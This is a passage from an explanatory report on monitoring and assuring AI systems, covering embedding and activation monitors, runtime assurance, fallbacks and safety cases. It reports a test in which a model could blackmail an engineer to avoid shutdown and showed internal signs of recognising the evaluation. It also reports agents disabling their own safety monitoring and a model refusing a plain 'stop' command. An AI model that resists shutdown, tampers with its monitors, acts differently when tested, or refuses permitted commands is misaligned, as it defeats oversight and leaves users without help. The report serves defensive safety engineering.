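Offshore wind turbines generate many alarms, and operators need help deciding what to repair. In *Safety Monitoring for Large Language Models*, Walker, Rothon and colleagues (2024) proposed a language model that reads the alarms and recommends maintenance work, much like the aircraft adviser in earlier sections. They also designed a monitor for the model based on SafeML, a method that uses statistical distances to monitor classifiers.

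SafeML checks for a shift away from familiar data, whereas the wind-turbine monitor measures how close a sentence is to any on a list of known unsafe sentences, such as advice to work without isolating the power. A separate network converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that represents its meaning, and the monitor raises an alarm if a new sentence's embedding is too close to that of an unsafe one.

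Walker and colleagues measured closeness with cosine similarity and the Wasserstein distance. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and is 1 when they point the same way. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one set must move, on average, to match those in another. For two lists of equal length, it is the average absolute difference between values in the same position after both lists are sorted.

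They tested both measures on sentences written and labelled by ChatGPT. The list contained 400 unsafe sentences, and the test used another 1,600 unsafe sentences and 400 safe ones:

| Measure | Threshold | Unsafe sentences flagged | Safe sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.6 | 86% | 23% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.7 | 52% | 9% |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.0013 | 61% | 37% |
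| Wasserstein distance | 0.00135 | 72% | 49% |

The plain cosine measure did much better, probably because sorting an embedding discards the position of each number, and the position carries much of the meaning. The lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a Wasserstein distance of 0, although they point in perpendicular directions. In a smaller test, the Wasserstein distance did better in three of ten categories of safety advice, but each category had only 20 safe and 20 unsafe sentences.

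Cosine similarity can be high between sentences with opposite meanings, a weakness that matters more for maintenance. "Follow safe practices" and "Ignore safe practices" had a similarity of 0.81, because they share most of their words and their subject. If the second sentence were on the list, a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 would also block the first. For the same reason, a sentence that gives the wrong torque would be close to one that gives the right torque.

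The study is also weak evidence about real maintenance advice. No expert had checked ChatGPT's sentences or labels, and Walker and colleagues tested the measures on these sentences instead of on the maintenance model's own responses. They call the results preliminary and say the results depended heavily on which unsafe sentences ChatGPT produced for the list.

In later work on offshore wind, some of the same researchers try to improve the model's advice by changing what it is given before it responds. Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues (2026) search technical manuals and safety documents separately and reserve space for both in the model's input. The model therefore receives the safety documents, but a monitor would still have to check that the response follows them.

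### Probes and other monitors that read activations

Some language model companies are developing monitors that read a model's activations. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates the idea with a network of three neurons. Researchers give the network many texts about cats and average each neuron's activations, which might come to 0.8, 0 and 0.35. They then use these averages as weights. A text with activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.70, while one with 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.08, so the first is more likely to be about cats. A safety probe works the same way, but its weights come from examples of deception or dangerous requests.

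A probe on a layer of 4,000 neurons needs only about 4,000 multiplications per token, because the language model has already calculated the activations. A guard model has to process the whole text again. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier research in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often sooner and with less computation than classifiers that read text.

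It also describes refinements, including moving averages, which reduce false alarms from single tokens. For example, a monitor could keep 90% of its previous average at each token and add 10% of the new score. Starting from 0, one token that scores 1 raises the average only to 0.1, and five in a row raise it to about 0.41. But a moving average also delays the alarm and can hide a harmful detail in a single token, such as a wrong unit.

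Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this kind of probe learns from labelled examples of harm, so, like a guard model, it may have difficulty with failures that are missing from its training data.

Access to activations does not always give a better monitor. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes with the model's output confidence for detecting hallucinations. In models with more than 410 million weights, output confidence did as well or better. But the probe could raise an alarm before the model wrote its first token. A medical or legal service could then block the answer or look up more documents before responding. The paper recommends using a probe together with output confidence, though it did not test the combination.

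A probe can also score well on a test for the wrong reason. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of activation monitors for agents, cites evidence that even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may have learned a shortcut instead of how to identify malicious content. The shortcut could be a phrase that happens to appear only in the malicious examples. A developer can check for this by adding the same phrase to harmless conversations and seeing whether the monitor's scores rise.

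The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (May 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into English, developed by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One network turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Anthropic trains them together to make the rebuilt vector match the original as closely as possible. Leaving important information out of the description makes the vector harder to rebuild. But the training rewards only the accuracy of the rebuilt vector, so a plausible description can still be wrong.

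Anthropic used the tool when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. The model did not blackmail him or mention that the situation might be a test, but the tool's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 sets of tests, the tool found signs in more than 5% of cases that the model recognized it was being tested. In most of them, the model almost never mentioned being tested.

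This offers a way to estimate d, the share of tests that a model recognises. The earlier calculation of how many test responses are needed depended on d, but nobody could observe it. If d were 5%, developers would need about 5% more responses. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the tool's descriptions, and it could be too low if the tool misses some signs of recognition.

Such tools are becoming more important because models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this was one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, changed its priorities over the past year. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder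 to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The team now works partly on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. Lindsey thinks improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that read activations has become more urgent.

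## Acting on an alarm

A monitor makes a system safer only if its alarm leads to a safe action in time. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice warned "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio. The warnings were correct, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. A system called Auto GCAS saved the aircraft by automatically rolling the wings level and pulling up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at the average rate of the dive.

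### A simple controller behind a complex one

Auto GCAS follows a pattern called runtime assurance, which has the same structure as the Swedish "safety cage". A capable component that engineers cannot fully verify (in the F-16, the pilot) is in control most of the time, and a monitor can switch control to a simpler fallback that they can verify.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the pattern to the "Simplex architecture", which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. Lui Sha described the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". The standards body ASTM turned the pattern into a standard for drones in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, covers any function that developers have not assured by the usual aviation methods, including neural networks. It also requires a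 component that checks incoming data, because a monitor with a faulty altitude reading would switch at the wrong moment.

The guarantee does not depend on how the complex component works, so developers can retrain a network without verifying the monitor and fallback again. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the pattern to learned components and allows them to behave unexpectedly, as long as this cannot affect the safety of the aircraft. But ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed component.

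As with the safety cage, the strict requirements move from the complex function to the other parts. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the complex function would need DAL A because its failure would be catastrophic, then the monitor, switch and fallback need DAL A instead. This rules out a guard model as the monitor, but not a short program that compares torque values with the manual.

The pattern also protects the system only when a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can handle it. ASTM has designers work out the conditions that each monitor and fallback covers, and allows operation only where the two overlap. For example, if a drone's monitor works day and night but its fallback lands by camera and needs daylight, the drone must stay on the ground at night.

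### When the switch has to act

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no fallback can prevent the crash. A monitor that waits for a safety rule to be broken therefore acts too late. The monitor has to check whether the system is still in a state from which the fallback can keep it within its limits from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls this a recoverable state.

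For a car that brakes at b metres per second squared, an obstacle at distance d leaves it in a recoverable state if

d ≥ v² / (2b),

where v is its speed. At 50 km/h and 8 m/s², this distance is 12.1 metres. But the monitor checks only at intervals, and the complex controller can make things worse between checks. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test for this. The monitor assumes that the complex controller acts for one more interval and that the fallback takes over after that. If this could lead to an unsafe state, the monitor has to switch now.

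Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks. The car would cover 1.4 metres before the next check and then need 12.6 metres to stop, for a total of 14 metres. The half-second delay from the earlier braking example adds about 7 metres, so the switch has to act when the obstacle is about 21 metres away, when a human observer might see nothing wrong.

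ASTM calls the limit the system must never cross the "predefined bounds" and the limit at which the fallback takes over the "trigger threshold". Designers have to leave enough margin between the two to cover every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. A larger margin causes more false alarms, so ASTM asks for an acceptable false alarm rate. It also asks designers to prevent "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth. The car could avoid this by switching to the fallback at 21 metres and returning control only when the road is clear for 30 metres.

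The set of recoverable states is much harder to calculate for an aircraft. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), engineers can work out simple conditions in advance, which take little computing to check during operation but may be too cautious. They can also calculate the possible outcomes during operation, which takes longer. One such design uses a stored safe manoeuvre if the calculation does not finish in time.

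### The minimal risk condition

A driver-assistance system can fall back on the driver. A driverless car has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, normally a standstill, that keeps the risk low when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. Where it stops matters, because a car on the hard shoulder is fairly safe, but one on a railway crossing may be in more danger than before the alarm.

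*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) specifies some of the triggers for automated valet parking. The car may drive itself at no more than 30 km/h. It must go directly to the minimal risk condition if it recognises misuse or damage. If a brief positioning error makes it appear to have left its operational design domain, it may continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside. After a stop, it can leave the minimal risk condition if a driver takes over. Parking areas are an easy case because a slow car can stop almost anywhere in them.

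In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules for all kinds of automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations of this kind. In April, SAE had pointed out that the draft required manufacturers to report when a car failed to reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not when it reached that condition but stopped in an unsafe place. SAE's comment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), adds that the draft did not define an unsafe place. Under such a rule, a car that stopped on a railway crossing could count as a success.

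The German Aerospace Center chose a more drastic fallback for a cargo drone. If the drone crosses the virtual fence around its permitted area, the monitor ends the flight. This keeps the drone from flying over populated areas, as Nagarajan and colleagues explain, but ending a flight above a city would be dangerous.

### Fallbacks for a language model

A language model has no brakes, but its operator can respond to an alarm in several ways. For the maintenance adviser and the household agent from earlier sections, they compare as follows:

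| Response to an alarm | When it helps | When it is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | The technician can wait and look in the manual | The technician is halfway through a job and carries on from memory |
| Generate a new answer | The error varies from one draw to the next | The model usually gets this question wrong |
| Show the approved text | The manual covers the question | The program shows the page for another variant of the aircraft |
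| Hand over to a person | An engineer has the time and knows the situation | Nobody replies before the technician has to act |
| Stop the agent | The agent has left nothing unfinished | The stove is on and the agent is outside the kitchen |

Generating a new answer looks harmless, but it gives the monitor another chance to miss an unsafe one. Take the monitor from the earlier worked example, which catches 80% of unsafe responses and blocks 10% of safe ones. On a prompt designed to defeat the model's safeguards, 90% of the responses might be unsafe. If the operator withholds every blocked response, the user receives an unsafe one in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases. With one retry, this rises to

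0.18 + 0.73 × 0.18 = 31%,

because the monitor blocks 73% of first attempts. If the program keeps trying until a response passes, the user receives an unsafe one in 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.09) = 67% of cases. On ordinary prompts, where 5% of responses are unsafe, unlimited retries raise the rate only from 1.0% to about 1.2%. An operator should therefore limit the number of retries and treat the first alarm as a sign that the prompt may be a difficult one.

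Showing the approved text avoids asking the model for another answer. But if the language model also chooses which page to show, it can repeat the mistake that caused the alarm, and the technician will have more reason to trust the result because it comes from the manual. The program should instead choose the page using the task number and the aircraft's registration.

Handing over to a person works only if the person can keep up. If the adviser sends an engineer 20 questions an hour and each takes five minutes to answer, the engineer gets 100 minutes of work every hour and the queue keeps growing. EASA told the September 2026 conference that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. The engineer also needs to see the whole conversation, since the last question may make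 no sense without it.

Stopping an agent can cause the harm that the monitor predicted. If the monitor stops the household agent after it has left the kitchen with the stove on, the stove stays on. The fallback has to turn off the stove first, or call someone who can. Developers therefore need to define a safe final state for each task, as car makers do with the minimal risk condition. They also need to identify actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment, because the monitor has to check these before the agent carries them out.

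### Checking the driving decisions of a language model

A language model's driving decisions are easier to check than most of its other output, because a conventional program can calculate where the car would go. In *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 chose lanes on a simulated three-lane motorway. At each decision, it received a written description of the surrounding cars and answered "left", "middle" or "right".

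A second program then looked for steering and acceleration commands that would take the car into that lane. It had to keep a minimum distance from every place where another car might be over the next few moments. If it found a solution, the car carried it out. Otherwise, the program told GPT-4 that the choice was unsafe and asked for another. If the new choice also failed, the car stayed in its lane and braked at a rate of

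(v² − u²) / (2g),

where v is its own speed, u is the speed of the car in front and g is the gap between them, less a small reserve. At 30 metres per second behind a car doing 20, a gap of 50 metres requires braking at 5 m/s², which is hard but possible. A gap of 20 metres requires 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The fallback is therefore safe only if the check fails early enough.

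The car had no collisions in five runs of 300 steps, while a comparison system with a simpler safety rule crashed in four of its five. This is encouraging evidence for the verifier, but the test was very small, and a car that crashed in 45% of runs would still have a 5% chance of completing five without a crash. The method also relied on the predicted ranges always containing the other cars' true positions, and its emergency braking did not account for the car behind. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the average delay of 1.7 seconds was unrealistic for real driving.

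Unlike a guard model, the verifier doesn't need to judge the language model's reasoning. It checks a lane choice the same way regardless of what produced it. But it covers only the consequences it calculates. A delivery van can avoid a collision on every move and still run out of charge before it reaches its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore checks whether a high-level command still allows the vehicle to pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

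### Thirty spoken commands

Feakins and colleagues tested in June 2026 what happens when a language model stands between a person's command and the car. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a speech-recognition program called Whisper turns the driver's words into text. A language model then reads the text and chooses a command for the car. They spoke 30 commands into a laptop's microphone, ten each for motorway driving, intersections and parking, and repeated the test with four models. They also compared each choice with a baseline that picks commands by keyword:

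| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 seconds (model only) | 105.1 seconds | 19 of 30 (63%) |

At 50 km/h, a car covers 25 metres during the shortest mean delay and almost 1.5 kilometres during the longest response. Gemini took 103 of those 105 seconds. It reasons before it answers, and Feakins and colleagues consider such models entirely unsuitable for use in cars. They gave up testing the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview because it was too slow. A smaller model might respond faster, but a car needs a guaranteed maximum delay, which a low average doesn't provide. The car can at least detect this failure using only a clock, and start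 its fallback if no command arrives within, say, one second.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the default model in Talk2Drive, answered the request "Stop here please" with "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The refusal left the car moving, although refusing is usually the cautious choice for a chatbot. The other three models and the keyword baseline chose to stop. A car maker could therefore let a simple program handle "stop" without waiting for the language model.

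Other errors began in Whisper's transcription. When the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, Whisper gave Claude an empty text, and Claude chose a move to the left. In the GPT-5.2 run, Whisper turned an English sentence about leaving after an event into Welsh, and the model still chose a command. Whisper got 9% to 17% of words wrong on average, depending on the run. An ordinary program could reject an empty text and ask the driver to repeat the request, but a plausible sentence with one wrong word would be harder to catch.

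The agreement figures measure how often each model matched the baseline, not how often it was right. For "Please speed up", the baseline chose to move to the left lane. All four models did the same and were scored as fully agreeing, even though the driver had not asked to change lanes. A model that simply accelerated would have been scored as wrong. The ranking is also uncertain because the test used only 30 commands. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 83% for GPT-5.2 and 39% to 73% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Feakins and colleagues present the test as proof that these failures can occur and make no claim about how often they would occur on the road.

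### Why two safeguards can miss the same case

Suppose a car has two camera networks, and each misses one pedestrian in ten. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in a hundred times. But suppose one pedestrian in ten stands in front of a low sun, where each network misses 90%, and each misses only 1.1% of the others. The overall miss rate of each network is still one in ten, but the chance that both miss is

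0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.011² ≈ 0.081,

or about eight in a hundred. This happens even if the two networks make their errors independently in any given light, because the same pedestrians are difficult for both. In general, if both networks have a chance q of missing a particular case, the chance that both miss is the average of q², which equals the square of the average plus the variance of q. The more the cases differ in difficulty, the less the second network helps.

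If a lidar replaces the second camera and also misses one pedestrian in ten, but regardless of the light, the camera and lidar together miss one in a hundred. That is about an eighth as many as the two cameras missed, even though the lidar alone is no better than the camera it replaced, because the lidar and the remaining camera mostly miss different pedestrians.

A language model and its guard model often learn from similar web text, so they may share a misconception about a part. They also read the same prompt, so a request worded to mislead the first may mislead the second. In the tests by Feng and colleagues described earlier, even guard models in an ensemble tended to miss the same failures. To estimate the benefit of a guard, a company therefore needs to measure the guard's recall on the model's own mistakes, because recall on errors that people wrote for a test can be much higher.

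A monitor can reduce this overlap by using a different source of information. ASTM notes that monitors may use different methods and inputs. A program that looks up the torque in the manual does not depend on web content about torque, but it will repeat any mistake in the manual.

The model must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and fallback run correctly in every cycle. An agent that can change files or settings on its monitor's computer could break this condition. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had weakened the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring"). Operators can run the monitor on a separate machine, under an account that the agent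 cannot use, and block the agent's actions whenever the monitor stops responding.

### Delegated oversight

Independence matters more when nobody is watching. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. According to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposal introduces two forms of oversight for these operations, both intended to meet the AI Act's requirement of effective human oversight. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring and is designed to emulate an attentive human.

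A remote overseer can respond only to the failures that the system reports. If the system reports 80% of its failures and the person resolves 90% of those in time, 72% of all failures are resolved in time. More training for the person cannot raise this above 80%, because the person is never alerted to the other 20%.

Delegated oversight avoids waiting for a person, but it requires engineers to specify what an attentive human would notice. They can do this for altitude or distance from other aircraft, and can show that a conventional program checks these reliably. For signs of trouble that are harder to define, they may be tempted to train another neural network. If that network learns from the same flight data as the system it oversees, both may fail in the same rare conditions, as two cameras can when they face a low sun.

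## Making the safety argument and keeping it valid in service

Hazard tables, test results and monitor figures need an explanation of why they are enough to show that a system is safe. Many industries require that explanation in the form of a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Offshore oil and the railways followed after accidents of their own. With safety cases, the regulator sets goals and the company that builds or runs the system shows how it meets them, which suits technologies that change faster than detailed rules can.

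### Claims, evidence and context

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim sits in a rectangle at the top. A parallelogram below it shows the strategy for dividing the claim into smaller ones, such as one for each hazard. The branches end in circles, which represent evidence such as a test report. Rounded boxes at the side show the context, including the operational design domain, and ovals hold assumptions and justifications. A small diamond marks a claim that has not yet been supported.

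The drawing lets a reviewer examine each link separately. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that every step be deductive, meaning that the upper claim must be true if all the claims below it are true. Applying this rule often reveals missing evidence. For example, finding 99.9% of pedestrians in the test does not imply that the network will find 99.9% on the road, unless another claim establishes that the test images represent the road.

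### AMLAS and SMIRK

In 2021, the University of York published AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It divides the safety argument for a machine-learning component into six stages, which together produce 34 documents, data sets and other pieces of evidence.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator, and publishes the whole safety case. When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a network with about 7.5 million weights checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one and the monitor does not reject the detection, the car brakes. The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a straight country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

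| AMLAS stage | What developers have to show | SMIRK's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which safety requirements the component has to meet | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements that follow from the scope | Find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, miss at most 7% within 50 metres, and make false detections in at most 0.1% of images |
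| 3. Data | Data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | 4,928 simulated scenes with eight pedestrian figures, and 100 with simple shapes such as cones |
| 4. Learning | A suitable model that passes the developers' own tests | A log of design choices and results on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | Independent tests on data that played no part in development | Results from another company's engineers on 208,884 images, with figures the network had not seen |
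| 6. Deployment | A whole system that works and copes with the component's errors | 38 driving scenarios, the same scenarios with small random changes, a log of known errors, and the monitor |

The safety case is long even for this tiny domain, and Borg and colleagues found that the team needed training to agree on what counted as an error. For example, if the network detects a child but draws a box that overlaps too little with the correct one, the detection counts as false, even though braking would be right.

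### What SMIRK's monitor contributes

SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder that reconstructs the part of the image containing the supposed pedestrian. If the reconstruction is poor, the car does not brake and leaves the decision to the driver. Three claims in the safety case depend on this monitor: that the component rejects objects unlike its training data, that the system detects erroneous inputs and outputs, and that it responds to them acceptably.

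On the verification data, the monitor had these effects:

| Measure | Requirement | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 metres | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK fails the requirement on false detections without the monitor, but with it the car misses about 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. The last row is also a problem for the safety case, because the written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, while the test report records a pass against a limit of 3%.

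The monitor removed 307 false detections within 80 metres, but it also removed 2,762 correct ones, or nine for each false one. The results by pedestrian group show that 2,546 of those correct detections were of a single figure, a male road worker. The figures in the training images wore casual or business clothes, so his work clothes probably looked unfamiliar. An assessor who read only the overall miss rate would not learn that the monitor works much worse for road workers.

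The team could accept extra misses because it rated needless braking as the greater hazard. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but can do almost nothing when the car brakes hard for a cone. In a driverless car, the same monitor with the same error rates would undermine the safety case, because nobody would be there to brake.

In the driving tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 basic scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape in 26 runs. Even if those runs were independent, they would only support a claim that it wrongly brakes for such shapes less than about 11% of the time. They also provide little evidence about how it responds to dogs, prams or posters of people, since the simulator contains only what someone puts in it.

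### A case for the maintenance adviser

The same kind of argument for the maintenance adviser would start from the claim that the adviser is acceptably safe for use by licensed technicians working on one aircraft type. Suppose the airline has built the structured form described earlier, with a remarks field for anything that does not fit. A conventional program checks the form against the manual, a guard model reads the remarks, and after an alarm the technician sees the approved text.

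In the table, "supported" means the airline can produce the evidence with established methods. "Partly" means the evidence leaves a known gap, and "unsupported" means nobody has an accepted way to close that gap.

| Claim | Evidence | Mark | Needs a monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list covers the serious ways an answer can cause harm | System-theoretic process analysis and expert review | Partly | No |
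| Only licensed technicians use the adviser, for the declared aircraft and manual revision | Software checks before each question | Supported | Yes |
| The model's training data suit the task | The supplier's documentation | Unsupported | No |
| The model usually fills in the form correctly | Repeated tests with varied wording | Partly | No |
| Values, units and task numbers match the manual | A checking program traced to its requirements | Supported | Yes |
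| The steps are complete and in order | The same program | Supported | Yes |
| The answer concerns the part the technician means | The technician confirms the part number | Partly | No |
| The remarks contain nothing unsafe | The guard model | Unsupported | Yes |
| After an alarm, the technician gets the right text in time | Trials with technicians | Partly | Yes |
| The other claims stay true in service | Logs, audits and control of updates | Partly | Yes |

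Six of the ten claims need a monitor, including all three that the airline can fully support. The guard model leaves the widest gap. In tests by Feng and colleagues, guard models caught less than a third of failures of kinds that were not in their training data. The airline cannot justify marking the main claim as supported as long as the remarks field stays.

The safety argument relies heavily on the monitor because testing the model and monitor separately takes far fewer trials than testing the model alone. Suppose the airline will tolerate one wrong torque in 20,000 answers. Under the 3/p formula, engineers testing the model alone would have to check 60,000 answers and find no error. If the monitor catches 99% of wrong torques, the model may be wrong once in 200 answers. Engineers can support that limit with 600 error-free answers, and the 99% catch rate with 300 wrong torques, all caught.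 The airline then needs 900 trials instead of 60,000, but its confidence in the combined claim drops from 95% to about 90% because either test could mislead.

Engineers save this work only if they can make up the 300 errors. If they had to collect them from the model, which gets one answer in 200 wrong, they would again have to check 60,000 answers. Made-up errors are a fair test for a program that compares two numbers, because the comparison works the same way whatever produced the wrong number. But to test a guard model, engineers need the language model's own mistakes.

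### Guarding the model or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that designers should trust a machine learning model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that they can assure. Traditional assurance requires engineers to understand critical components almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They contrast their approach with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which seeks assurance of the model itself.

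They treat the two as ends of a spectrum because many guards also need machine learning. For example, a guard that keeps a car away from pedestrians needs it to detect them. The adviser's checking program avoids this difficulty because it has the manual. For language models in general, they hold that engineers cannot assure the guardrails inside a model and can assure external guards only weakly. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) object to the shift in attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

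Habli and colleagues also want assurance of the whole system, but they put more into the case. Their "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) argument has four parts:

- An ethics argument weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and people's autonomy, and justifies the trade-offs to those affected.
- A system argument covers hazards, backup components, monitoring and human oversight.
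- A third argument covers models trained for one purpose, and uses AMLAS.
- A fourth covers general-purpose models, with evidence from evaluations, independent audits and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

The parts of a safety case have to connect. For example, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis might suggest a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. The doctors' claim that this risk is under control depends on the penalty the model received for such recommendations during training, so the case should link the claim to that technical choice.

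On the dependability view, an airline should remove the remarks field, since no assured component can check it. The BIG argument would allow the airline to keep the field if evaluations of the model and the benefit to technicians justify the remaining risk. With guards as weak as those in the published tests, removing the field is the safer choice. But the dependability view offers little help with questions such as whether to log everything technicians ask. The logs would improve monitoring but also let managers watch their staff. An ethics argument would at least record who accepted that trade-off and why.

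### Doubts about safety cases

Some critics doubt the value of safety cases themselves. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them because they look sensible. They also cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 people on board. The official review showed how a safety case can turn into a paper exercise. A team assigned to argue that a product is safe also has a motive to collect supporting evidence and stop looking for evidence against it.

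A further objection is that a safety case by definition concerns a specific application and environment, and a general-purpose model has neither. Developers of the most capable models have therefore tried to argue about the model alone, for example that it cannot help someone build a weapon or that people can keep it under control. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes 16 arguments that could go into such a case and ranks them by practicality, by the confidence they could give, and by whether they would still work for very powerful systems. The three best were monitoring, reading the model's written reasoning, and using testbeds, though none of the 16 got full marks. Reading the reasoning has become less promising as models write less of it down.

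Habli and colleagues respond that claims about a model's capabilities already depend on unstated context. A model that explains how to make a pathogen does harm only if a hostile person reads the explanation and can get the materials. They want the safety case to state these conditions, so that developers can see which risks to reduce in the model and which in the world around it.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan set out to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier models, but their definition of a safety case still requires "a given context". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the claims and arguments that such cases can use. In their study of language models in cars, Feakins and colleagues took up a question from the GSN standard, "What if I can't convince myself", and published their argument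 with its unfinished branches marked.

Marking gaps in a safety case is a good answer to the criticism that such cases are just paperwork, because a case that may turn out to be incomplete is harder to write as a formality. The objection about context is harder to answer. The adviser has one aircraft type, one manual and a known group of users, while almost anyone can ask a public chatbot almost anything.

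### Evidence held by the developer and the deployer

The evidence for the adviser would come from two companies. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes "upstream" work on a general model from "downstream" work on a particular product. Downstream engineers mostly trace the causal chains that lead to a hazard, while upstream researchers try to steer increasingly capable models towards safe behaviour.

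Neither the model's developer nor the airline can write the whole safety case alone. The developer has the weights, the training data, the activations and the results of its own evaluations, but does not know which torque values are critical. The airline has the hazard analysis, the manual, the aircraft records and the technicians' questions, but cannot find out whether the training data included obsolete manuals.

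Car makers have a similar problem with bought-in parts. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds its argument on its suppliers' arguments. A model supplier could, for example, guarantee that a specific version of its model, run with stated settings, fills in forms of up to 50 fields in the right format in 99.9% of requests. The airline would then check that it uses those settings and that its forms have no more than 50 fields.

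The developer's existing safety evidence rarely takes this form. An evaluation showing that a model gives little help with biological weapons may matter greatly to the public, but it does not support any row of the adviser's table. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. The documentation must include the intended tasks, the input and output formats, and the type and origin of the training data, but it need not include test results for the customer's task. An airline would have to obtain those results by contract or produce them itself.

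The regulator also needs access to the evidence. EASA suggests that authorities ask early on which of it they can review directly and which parts may need an independent assessor.

### Drift and incidents

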